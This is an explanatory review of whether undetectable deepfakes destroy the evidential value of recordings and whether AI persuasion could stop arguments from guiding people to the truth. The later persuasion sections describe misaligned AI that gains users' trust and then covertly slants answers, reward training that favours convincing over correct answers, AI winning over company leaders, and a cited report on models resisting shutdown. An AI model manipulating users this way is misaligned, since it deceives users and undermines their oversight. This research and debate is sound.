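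Dashti argues that a missing C2PA record is not enough to rule out footage from witnesses with ordinary phones. Investigators usually calculate a file's hash when they collect it and log everyone who handles it afterwards. Dashti points out that this proves the file has not changed since then, but it could already have been a complete fake when they collected it. The judges therefore need evidence of what happened to the file before that, or other evidence of the event itself.

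### How newsrooms verify footage

Journalists face the same gap, usually with less time. They first look for the earliest copy of a video. They also try to reach the person who filmed it and ask for the original file and anything else that person recorded that day. Someone who was there can usually answer questions about what happened before and after the clip.

Journalists compare landmarks in a recording with maps and satellite images to find where it was made. Shadows help them work out when. If a soldier 1.8 metres tall casts a shadow 1.8 metres long, the sun was 45 degrees above the horizon. At a known place, the length and direction of a shadow narrow the recording down to two times of year, and weather records may rule out one of them.

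A forger can copy a real street from photographs and may also get the shadows right, so a video that matches a real place could still be fake. The strongest confirmation comes from records that the forger doesn't control. If a video shows an airstrike, a satellite company's pictures from before and after should show new damage in the same spot. Videos from unconnected witnesses help in the same way.

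The BBC's *Anatomy of a Killing* (2018) worked out where and when a video was filmed in which soldiers led away two women and two young children and shot them. Cameroon's government had dismissed the video as fake. The reporters matched a line of hills in the background to an area near Zelevet in northern Cameroon. Satellite pictures showed when the buildings in the video had stood there, and the soldiers' shadows narrowed the date to between 20 March and 5 April 2015. In 2020, a Cameroonian military court convicted soldiers over the killings.

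## Would undetectable fakes end the value of recordings as evidence?

Recordings would still be useful evidence even if nobody could tell fakes from real ones, but their value would depend much more on who supplied them and whether anyone else could confirm what they show. A clip from a trusted reporter would lose little value, while a single clip from an unknown witness would lose a great deal, because it would count for about as much as that person's word. Philosophers disagree about how serious this change would be, and some doubt that it is much of a change.

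### Recordings as a check on what people say

Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, makes the most far-reaching argument, because it concerns ordinary speech as well as video. It goes like this:

1. People can reasonably believe what others tell them partly because anyone who lies or speaks carelessly risks their reputation.
2. Recordings increase that risk, because a speaker rarely knows whether one exists that could prove them wrong.
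3. Recordings can do this only because people give them more authority than someone's word.
4. Once everyone knows that convincing fakes exist, a recording will count as just one more person's word.
5. Speakers will then have less reason to be honest and careful, and listeners will have less reason to believe them.

Rini calls recordings an "epistemic backstop", something to fall back on when people's accounts conflict. Sometimes a recording corrects a false statement directly. President Nixon denied involvement in the Watergate cover-up for months. Then a tape emerged of him ordering the CIA to interfere in the FBI's investigation, and he resigned within weeks.

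Rini thinks the mere possibility of a recording matters more. In 2017, President Trump fired the FBI director, James Comey, who said he was fired for refusing to help suppress an investigation. Trump hinted that he had tapes of their conversations, then admitted he had none. Many observers found Comey's account more credible because he had given it despite having good reason to fear that a tape existed.

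Recordings have this authority because watching one is more like seeing an event than hearing about it. Rini once saw a 19th-century painting of a temple in Sicily that didn't match her memory of the place. A photograph confirmed her memory. The painter had rearranged the scene to make a better picture. A painting is only as reliable as its painter, and Rini fears that people will come to see recordings the same way.

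Recordings could lose their value as evidence even if fakes fooled few people. Rini imagines a recording of a candidate plotting with foreign spies. The candidate calls it a deepfake, experts argue for weeks, and the public splits along party lines. After several such disputes, nobody would regard any recording as conclusive.

One objection is that people have known for decades that photographs can be altered, yet recordings kept their value as evidence. Rini replies that video has served as the check on photographs. In 2019, when a photograph seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a rally, a journalist looked for a video of the same moment. If people stop trusting video, they will have no more authoritative kind of recording to turn to.

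The weakest part of Rini's argument is her suspicion that people lie less than they did before recordings were common. She gives no measurements to support it, and she describes her predictions as speculative.

### Why genuine videos lose value too

Don Fallis's argument in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* does not depend on how speakers behave. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, set out its steps before criticising it:

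1. The higher a video's likelihood ratio, the more information it carries about an event.
2. If viewers can't tell a fake from a genuine video, the two carry the same information for them.
3. Fakes make it more likely that viewers will see a video of an event that never happened.
4. All videos of that kind, including the genuine ones, therefore carry less information than before.

In one illustration, a video of a politician committing a crime had a 90% chance of being true before deepfakes spread and has a 50% chance now. If a viewer thought the crime was as likely as not before watching, the video's likelihood ratio was 9 and is now 1, so it no longer provides any information about whether the crime happened.

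This harms even people who never fall for a fake. A viewer who refuses to believe any video of a crime, for example, learns nothing from the real ones. Hyska, another philosopher, similarly argues that if inspection can't distinguish fakes from genuine videos, genuine video loses its separate identity, even though cameras work the same way as before.

Some philosophers think that even a few fakes could deprive viewers of knowledge. They draw on an example in which someone drives through an area full of fake barns and happens to look at the only real one. The driver's belief that it is a barn is true, but only by luck. In *Video on demand*, Harris (2021) suggests that a viewer who happens to watch a genuine video among many fakes might be in the same position.

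Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, argues that under one leading theory of knowledge, fakes aren't harmless just because they are rare. The theory has to explain why someone with a lottery ticket doesn't know that it will lose, however long the odds, so a low probability of error can't be enough for knowledge. Most practical decisions, though, depend on probability. A viewer who is 99% sure that a bridge has collapsed should take another road, whether or not this counts as knowing.

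Fallis told Axios, in *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), that if deepfakes became cheap and easy, videos would be no better evidence than drawings. Undetectable fakes would have this effect only if people also made them often enough, and few would bother to fake a video of a fallen tree blocking a village road.

### Trusted sources

Harris thinks predictions of catastrophe overlook how much people already rely on the source of a video. In *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, he borrows an example from the philosopher Barry Stroud, in which a man wakes up locked in a room full of televisions. The man can check whether the screens agree with one another, but not whether any of them shows the real world. People who learn about distant events from video are in a somewhat similar position, since they can't visit every place they see. But unlike the man, they can find out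 who supplied a video and how reliable that source has been.

On this view, a video from a reputable broadcaster is strong evidence and a realistic clip from an anonymous account is weak evidence. Harris denies that this dependence on the source is new, because people could always mislead with video by changing its speed, using lookalikes or giving it a false caption.

Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, points out that a defender of Rini could reply that judging videos by their source is what she meant by treating them as testimony. If so, the two sides largely agree about how people should treat video in future, but disagree about how much this differs from the past. Harris seems to understate the difference. A false caption can make a real riot appear to have happened in another city, but the forger still needs footage of a riot. Before AI, even someone with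 no reputation to lose would have found it hard to produce a detailed video of a particular person committing a crime that never happened.

### Costs and punishments

Atencia-Linares and Artiga compare photographs and videos with animal signals, which can also be faked. Signals can stay reliable if senders and receivers both benefit from accuracy, if faking takes more effort or resources than honesty, or if cheats are punished. They argue that all three conditions helped keep photography reliable. Families want albums of things that happened, for example, and newspapers punish photographers who alter their pictures.

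Their argument that deepfakes are difficult to make is weaker now than it was in 2022. At that time, they could say that a convincing deepfake required editing skill, a powerful computer and a lot of footage of the target. They conceded that images might stop being reliable signals if honest and dishonest ones became equally easy to make. That is now nearly true of short clips, so the reliability of those clips depends more on shared interests and punishment. Punishment works only if someone can identify the cheat, which again requires knowing who supplied the video.

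They also argue that relying on videos can make sense even when most are fake, if believing a fake does little harm. Suppose that ignoring a genuine video of an approaching flood is 20 times as bad as fleeing from a fake one. People should then leave home even if only one such video in ten is genuine. This reasoning justifies acting as if the video were genuine, but gives little reason to believe that it is. It doesn't help a jury, because wrongly believing a video of a crime could mean imprisoning an innocent person.

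Habgood-Coote gives a different reason why people could trust photographs. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, without knowing who they are. He argues that someone who looks at a news photograph similarly relies on a whole practice, with rules for taking, editing and publishing pictures. Fakes break those rules, but people have always broken them to some extent, so deepfakes make an imperfect practice worse without changing what kind of evidence a recording is.

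Some historical evidence supports him. William Mumler sold photographs of supposed ghosts, and after his trial in 1869 a New York newspaper asked who could trust a photograph from then on. In 1898, film-makers used toy boats to fake naval battles of the Spanish-American War, and the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody fakes". In the 1920s, the New York Evening Graphic still printed staged and composite pictures of current scandals.

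News photography became more reliable mainly because journalists changed their rules, not because cameras improved. In the 1880s, reporters openly added invented details to their stories, and "fake" was a neutral word for this. By the late 1890s the word had become an insult, and news photographers later used it against colleagues who altered pictures. Habgood-Coote thinks people focus too much on detection software. He suggests treating "deepfake" as a similar term of criticism, taking down tools that make deepfakes, and removing the profit from deepfake pornography.

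Habgood-Coote's history shows that photography can recover from a period of widespread faking. But news photographers had editors who could dismiss them and colleagues whose respect they wanted, and those pressures don't apply to someone posting anonymously. New rules could therefore make professional footage more trustworthy without doing much for a stranger's clip. Habgood-Coote also described deepfakes as mostly unconvincing, which was fair in 2022 but no longer is.

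### One clip, a reporter's clip and fifty clips

Three cases illustrate what these arguments imply. In each, a video appears to show a councillor punching a man in a town square, and nobody can tell whether it is real by examining it.

In the first case, an anonymous account posts the clip. If the councillor has bitter enemies and an election is a week away, Fallis's argument applies almost in full, and the clip is little better as evidence than an anonymous letter making the same accusation. Harris would agree, since nobody vouches for the clip. It can still be a useful lead, because it shows a place, a time of day and other people whom investigators can look for.

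Suppose that a known reporter says she filmed the same clip herself. She would probably lose her career if she had faked it, so the clip is strong evidence, as Harris and Habgood-Coote would predict. Rini distinguishes two things that listeners need from a speaker, sincerity and competence. If fakes are undetectable, the recording can't prove that the reporter is sincere. But if she is, it still protects viewers from her mistakes better than a written account would, because it doesn't depend on her memory and may show things she failed to notice.

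As an invented example, suppose reporters' accounts of such incidents are seriously wrong 10% of the time through honest error and 1% of the time through lying. A recording that nobody could fake would remove nearly all of both kinds of error, and one that could be faked would still remove the honest errors.

This protection is weaker if the reporter received the clip from someone else, since she can then vouch only for the checks she made. Someone could also steal her account. Harris mentions a 2020 attack in which hackers posted a Bitcoin scam from more than 100 prominent Twitter accounts, including Barack Obama's. Signed recordings would reduce this risk.

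American courts have long treated photographs in much this way. According to *Deepfakes, Photographs, and Trust in Evidence* (Cheng, 2026), they traditionally accepted a photograph only to illustrate a witness's testimony, and the witness had to confirm that it was accurate. Surveillance cameras often recorded events that no one had seen, so courts began to accept evidence about the recording system in place of an eyewitness's confirmation.

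Cheng, a law professor, thinks that undetectable fakes would make courts rely again on witnesses to vouch for pictures, and that the existing rules could handle this. He expects jurors to adjust their trust, as people did when cheap colour printing made letterheads easier to forge than handwriting. The experiments on warnings suggest that this adjustment may be slow and clumsy, since many people still relied on a confession after accepting that it was fake.

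In the third case, fifty strangers each post a clip of the punch from a different position. If the clips are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, the combined ratio is more than 600 million. But one person may have made them all, as with the restaurant reviews. If there is a 1% chance that someone would produce such a set when no punch had happened, the combined ratio can't exceed 100, however many clips there are.

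Rini anticipated this problem. In 2016, Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, was accused of grabbing a reporter's arm. The campaign replied that not one camera had captured it, and journalists then found two recordings from different angles. The recordings were convincing partly because nobody thought anyone could quickly fake a video to answer a specific challenge. Harris accepts that AI could in principle mass-produce videos that are consistent with one another. Keeping fifty viewpoints consistent is harder than making one clip, but better generators may solve this technical problem.

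Fifty witnesses are much harder to fake than a recording. AI can run fifty online accounts with invented histories, which may be enough to fool people who are only scrolling. But an investigator can pick ten of the accounts and ask to meet their owners, and the forger would then need real people willing to lie.

The forger also can't control everyone who was in the square. If the punch never happened, shopkeepers and passers-by can say so, and their videos may show the councillor walking past peacefully. Habgood-Coote cites the philosopher Sandy Goldberg on the everyday reasoning "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". This reasoning works only where news travels freely. In a closed war zone or during an internet shutdown, there may be nobody to contradict the fifty false clips. Elsewhere, they may still go unchallenged for the first few hours.

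AI can therefore fake the appearance of agreement almost as easily as it can fake a single clip, but it can't fake independent agreement among people whom others can find and question. This supports Habgood-Coote's suggestion that we can check people's accounts against one another without giving any one source special authority. If he is right, the public could manage without Rini's backstop wherever there are enough witnesses.

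### Who loses most

Many serious disputes have only two witnesses. In 2018, a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it, and she released a recording she had made on her phone. Fukuda said he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, because he heard his voice only through his body. The public didn't believe him, and he soon had to resign. With today's voice cloning, he could have claimed more plausibly that the recording was fake, and there would have been no other witnesses to contradict him.

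Rini says that recordings mainly keep people honest about public events, but several of her best examples, including Nixon's tape and Fukuda's interview, were private conversations that only one device recorded. If fakes were undetectable, people would still have reason to fear lying about what happened in a crowded square, where dozens of phones may have recorded it, but much less reason to fear lying about what happened in an office.

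The loss would also hurt some witnesses more than others. Rini notes that video has sometimes allowed members of marginalised groups to confront a public that didn't believe them, as when Black Americans filmed police brutality. Probability theory shows why a reliable recording makes a witness's reputation matter less. Suppose a juror thinks a teenager's accusation against a police officer is 10% likely to be true, but would think it 50% likely if a doctor had made it. The table uses invented figures to show how likely the juror should think the accusation is after seeing a video of the incident.

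| Evidence | Teenager's accusation (%) | Doctor's accusation (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Video with a likelihood ratio of 500 | 98 | 99.8 | 2 |
| Video with a likelihood ratio of 3 | 25 | 75 | 50 |

A video almost closes the gap between them if it is hard to fake, but one that is easy to fake helps both a little and leaves the teenager further behind than before. In practice the gap could be even wider, because a juror who distrusts the teenager may also think he is more likely to have faked the video.

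Recordings have never served everyone equally well, however. Habgood-Coote points out that until the 1980s, manufacturers adjusted colour film to suit white skin, so photographs often hid darker faces in shadow. Distrust can also work against high-status people. Cheng notes that jurors who distrust doctors or scientists may reject sound expert evidence. He worries less about deepfakes themselves than about jurors who can't agree on any trusted source, because rules of evidence can't create that agreement.

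If a witness has no reputation, a newspaper or human rights group can sometimes check the clip and publish it under its own name, so that people can judge the organisation instead of the witness. The BBC did this for the video of the killings in Cameroon. But an organisation can investigate only a small share of the clips it receives, so its choice of which to check would help to decide whose evidence people believe.

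## Could AI become so persuasive that arguments no longer guide us to the truth?

Arguments can stop being a guide to the truth even if AI can't talk most people into most conclusions, and no experiment has come close to showing that it can. AI only has to be as convincing when it is wrong as when it is right. People can protect themselves by ignoring arguments they can't assess, but then they also miss true ones. If they rely on an AI adviser, they depend on whoever controls it.

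### Persuasive power and truth

The strong claim about superhuman persuasion is that an AI could persuade most people of most conclusions, true or false. For this claim to be true, people would have to change sides, keep the new belief long enough for it to matter, and act on it even when doing so leaves them somewhat worse off.

In experiments using text conversation, AI was more persuasive than skilled people by several points, and most of the effect was gone months later. This is much weaker than persuasion that would stop arguments from guiding us to the truth. The main comparison used questions about British policy on which reasonable people could disagree. It did not test whether AI could convince people to do something clearly unwise, such as handing their savings to a stranger.

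A persuader can also be powerful without its success being strong evidence that it is right. An AI that convinces 90% of listeners when it is right and 45% when it is wrong is dangerous, but being convinced by it is still some evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2. A weak AI that convinces 10% of listeners whether it is right or wrong does little harm, and its success provides no evidence. When researchers let GPT-4o make things up in the conspiracy theory experiments, its success provided hardly any evidence either.

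If an AI could convince 95% of listeners of false claims, it could convince at most 100% of true ones, so its success rate with true claims could be only about 1.05 times as high. The strong claim therefore implies that such an AI's arguments would be worthless as evidence, but an AI's arguments could be worthless even if the strong claim is false.

### The case for concern

In October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence", in a post reproduced in the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI*. By 2026, AI was arguably superhuman in the sense of being more persuasive than skilled individuals in text conversation, but not in the sense of the strong claim.

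Altman described a different danger two years later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). If the whole world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations, he said, the model might subtly convince everyone of something without anyone intending it. The interviewer, economist Tyler Cowen, was less worried because, as a professor, he finds people hard to persuade.

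Daniel Kokotajlo gave an earlier and more detailed account in *Persuasion Tools* (2020). He expected gradual progress, with defences improving too, and thought AI propaganda was unlikely to drive the world insane. But he worried that even a modest shift in favour of persuaders would make societies worse at noticing and solving problems. He argued that persuasion could improve early because software can learn from millions of conversations, while past propagandists had to rely on slow and noisy signals.

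Small advantages can also compound. Kokotajlo suggests that a tool that made ideas spread 10% better would be a big deal. If each person who received an idea passed it on to 10% more people, the twentieth round of sharing would reach nearly seven times as many people as it otherwise would, provided there were still enough new people to reach.

Kokotajlo expected political and religious groups to use these tools on their own members as well as on outsiders. People might willingly use a chatbot that strengthens their religious or political beliefs. Other AI safety researchers have described how this could lead people who fear manipulation by a rival group's AI to let only their own group's AI choose what they and their children see. The groups could then drift so far apart that they can no longer reason with one another.

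The same researchers doubt that a short conversation with a stranger could change anyone's important decisions, because people would have fared badly if strangers could easily exploit them. They worry more about long relationships, in which an assistant might be right for years about things its user can check, such as train times and recipes. The user would then start to trust it on questions they can't check, and let it summarise the news. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that such an assistant shouldn't be compared to a salesman, because trusting it would usually be in the user's interest.

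A good record on train times protects users less than it seems to, because an assistant that slants its answers only on immigration would have the same record as one that is honest about everything.

Such a slant could arise without anyone intending it. Developers can cheaply ask users whether an answer convinced them, but have to pay experts to find out whether it was correct. Training on users' approval will therefore favour convincing answers over correct ones wherever the two differ. In the 2025 persuasion experiments, researchers deliberately used a reward model to favour convincing answers, which made the downloadable models more persuasive and slightly less accurate.

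AI may be able to do serious harm without becoming so persuasive that arguments no longer guide us to the truth. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI only a little more persuasive than people could do great damage by winning over a few leaders, starting with the heads of AI companies. Political campaigns struggle to reach voters, but an AI trying to persuade five people who already use it every day would not have that problem. However, the average effect of AI persuasion on thousands of survey participants is a poor guide to how any one of those five would respond.

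### The case against

The effects measured so far are modest and mostly fade, larger models are only slightly more persuasive, and few people want a long political conversation with a machine. These limits matter less for an assistant that people consult every day, because it can renew a fading effect and already has their attention. In the closest test so far, a chatbot covertly argued about basic income for eight weeks and barely changed its users' views.

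Another limit on AI persuasion is that systems arguing opposite sides may roughly cancel each other out. Kokotajlo considered a more hopeful possibility, that the side with the truth would win if everyone had powerful software for arguing. He thought this unlikely because two decades of widespread internet use did not seem to have had that effect. Neither possibility would help people who listen only to their own side's AI.

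In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI has little room to improve on skilled human persuaders. They think persuasion has a high "irreducible error", meaning that much of the outcome depends on chance however good the persuader is, and that people are already close to the limit. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They point out that participants in most tests give up nothing by being persuaded, or are asked only for a small donation to charity, which people often give anyway.

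Later experiments give this argument some support. AI lost its lead over champion debaters when researchers restricted it to human typing speed and message length, which suggests that its advantage came from delivering more material faster rather than from understanding people better. In ordinary use, though, nobody restricts its speed. AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did, but donors gave away only part of a £1 bonus, which barely went against their own interests.

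*AI is not normal technology* (2026) replies that events are already proving the prediction false. It cites the debates in which GPT-4 had personal data about its opponents, suicides linked to chatbots, and a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion. Participants had nothing to lose in the debates, so the debates don't test the prediction. The other cases are much more serious and suggest that long conversations with a chatbot can contribute to some vulnerable people harming themselves or others. They don't show that AI is better at this than a manipulative person, or what the people involved would have done without it.

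Researchers can't ethically test the prediction by trying to get people to ruin themselves. Fraud may provide the best evidence, if investigators can compare how often AI systems and human criminals succeed with similar targets.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about forecasting political events, where it is easier to check. *AI is not normal technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute, which found that AI had overtaken the typical member of the public but was still about 20% behind "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of prediction. The institute projected that AI would match them by mid-2027. That would still fit the idea that people are near the limit, but if AI becomes much better than superforecasters, the idea will look weaker for persuasion too.

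### What trends can show

There is some evidence that more capable models are more persuasive. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, summarises an earlier experiment in which models tried to change people's views on nine controversial topics. More capable models were much more successful, and weaker ones often strengthened the views they were trying to change.

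The report's new tests, in which models tried to persuade another AI model, did not show the same pattern. A fairly small model from ByteDance succeeded in swaying a vote 91.7% of the time, compared with 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 65.3% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also usually failed to promote conspiracy theories when researchers told it to, so its low score may reflect its developer's safeguards more than a lack of ability. Success at persuading another AI may also be a poor guide to success with people.

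Existing trends can settle little, as a simple extrapolation shows. Suppose the strong claim requires an average effect of 50 points, about 40 more than in the 2025 experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues found that using ten times as much computation in training added 1.6 points. If developers increased computation tenfold every 18 months, gaining the extra 40 points would take more than 37 years and a 10²⁵-fold increase in computation, which is hardly realistic.

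But the same experiments found a gap of 3.5 points between two versions of GPT-4o that were released seven months apart and were probably the same size. At that rate, a gain of 40 points would take less than seven years. Both estimates are based on measurements, but they differ more than fivefold because one extrapolates from model size and the other from improvements in post-training. Neither trend can stay linear for long, because agreement can't rise above 100.

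The extrapolation also doesn't account for how long the effect lasts. In the 2026 experiments, about 15% of the AI's effect remained after 5 to 10 months. At that rate, an immediate effect of 50 points would shrink to about 7 points over the same period. That could decide most close elections, but it is far from controlling what people believe.

These trends are reasonable evidence that the next models will be somewhat more persuasive. But they provide almost no evidence about whether any model could convince people of things they have strong reasons to reject, because none of the measurements behind them tested that.

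### Ignoring arguments one can't assess

Before chatbots could argue well, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander described one defence against persuasive arguments in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different version of ancient history, and found him completely convincing. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, until the replies to those rebuttals convinced him again.

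Alexander escaped by reading other fringe historians. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another, so most had to be wrong. He concluded that feeling convinced was worthless as evidence in this field, and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe, however good an opposing argument sounded.

Alexander calls this policy epistemic learned helplessness. It makes sense if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, because the likelihood ratio is then 1. He applies it only to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for misleading arguments, and trusts his own reasoning elsewhere. AI could justify the policy for many more subjects, because it can produce in seconds a case as polished as Velikovsky's for almost any conclusion.

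Ignoring surprising arguments that you can't assess also means missing some true conclusions. Suppose a reader meets 100 such arguments, and ten of them have true conclusions. Ignoring them all avoids 90 false beliefs but misses ten true ones. Accepting them all would be better only if missing a truth does, on average, more than nine times as much harm as believing a falsehood. That could happen if one of the ten is a correct warning that a common medicine causes strokes.

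It also protects whatever a person already believes. Alexander points out that in some circles it sounds weird to say astrology doesn't work, so someone there who rejects weird ideas will keep believing in it. Similarly, in the conspiracy theory experiments, people who distrusted AI were harder to mislead but also harder to correct.

If everyone adopted the policy, society would lose more than any one reader would. Alexander notes that people who still take strange arguments seriously are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong. A sensible compromise is for specialists to examine new arguments while everyone else waits for their verdict. Doctors do something like this when they ignore an exciting study until larger reviews confirm it. The compromise works only if the specialists can resist persuasive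 AI and the public can tell real specialists from fake ones.

A reader can also set aside how convincing an argument feels and check its content. Software can verify a formal mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it, and anyone can compare a forecast with what happens. There are few such checks for moral and philosophical arguments, so it is hardest there to know whether ignoring a persuasive argument was wise.

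### Relying on an AI adviser

Users could also have an AI assess arguments for them. A person can't check 37 claims during a 14-minute conversation, but an AI adviser could, which would remove the persuader's advantage in speed. The adviser could also find what the persuader left out and present the best case for the other side.

The adviser also has to resist persuasion. In one of the Shanghai laboratory's tests, ten models tried to reverse another model's opinion, and even the least successful shifted it in the intended direction in 82.2% of attempts. Liu, Yu and colleagues then trained two small models to resist such attempts, which reduced their average change of opinion by 62% and 49% with no loss of general ability.

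However, the training rewarded the models for sticking to views they held strongly, true or not, so it taught them something close to epistemic learned helplessness, with the same drawback. A good adviser would change its mind only for good arguments, but a developer can train for that only on questions it knows the answers to.

Even a competent adviser leaves the user dependent on whoever controls it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on AI persuasion, warns that people may come to defer to assistants whose biases are for sale. A government could also require an adviser to dismiss certain criticisms. Users would have trouble telling an adviser that blocks manipulation from one that blocks inconvenient truths, because both would say that the arguments they rejected were misleading.

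Consulting several AI advisers helps, but their agreement is strong evidence only if they are independent. A second adviser that runs on the same model as the first would add little evidence. Advisers from different companies may also share errors, because the companies train them on much of the same text.

Users can test an AI adviser for bias by asking about the same policy twice, once as if a party they like had proposed it and once as if a party they dislike had. Outside researchers could do this systematically and publish the results. Such tests would not catch every hidden bias, but they would make a crude bias risky for the company behind the adviser.

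### How developers and regulators treat the risk

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, its December 2023 policy on severe risks from new models, covered persuasion. Its highest risk level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interests, which is close to the strong claim. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. It deals with persuasion through its rules for model behavior, limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

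Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even on the list of risks for further research. Of OpenAI's criteria, persuasion probably fits worst with the requirement that harm be immediate or irreversible, because its effects usually build up slowly and societies have time to respond. But a slow change in beliefs could still be irreversible if the people whose views have changed no longer want to go back.

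Google DeepMind, by contrast, added "harmful manipulation" to the dangerous capabilities it monitors in September 2025. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) describes these as capabilities that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. The company also said it had developed tests with human participants, and its experiments on policy, finance and health are of this type. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation as a form of misuse.

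"Substantially" is hard to turn into a threshold. A 13-point effect that shrinks to 2 points within a year might count as substantial just before an election but not in a long public debate. Thresholds for biological risks are easier to define because evaluators can ask whether a model helps someone complete a particular dangerous step.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that companies with the most advanced models should assess. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code's definition of manipulation includes attempts to influence important decision-makers as well as large populations. The code is voluntary, and companies that sign it set their own levels of acceptable risk.

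The code seems to have brought the subject back into OpenAI's formal policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet European and Californian requirements, covers harmful manipulation. The company now assesses manipulation under that framework but not under its Preparedness Framework, which it says remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

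These policies mostly concern people who deliberately use a model to manipulate others. They are less suited to the danger Altman described, in which a popular assistant gradually shifts its users' views without anyone intending it. Companies could test for this by randomly assigning volunteers to different assistants for a year and comparing how their opinions change.
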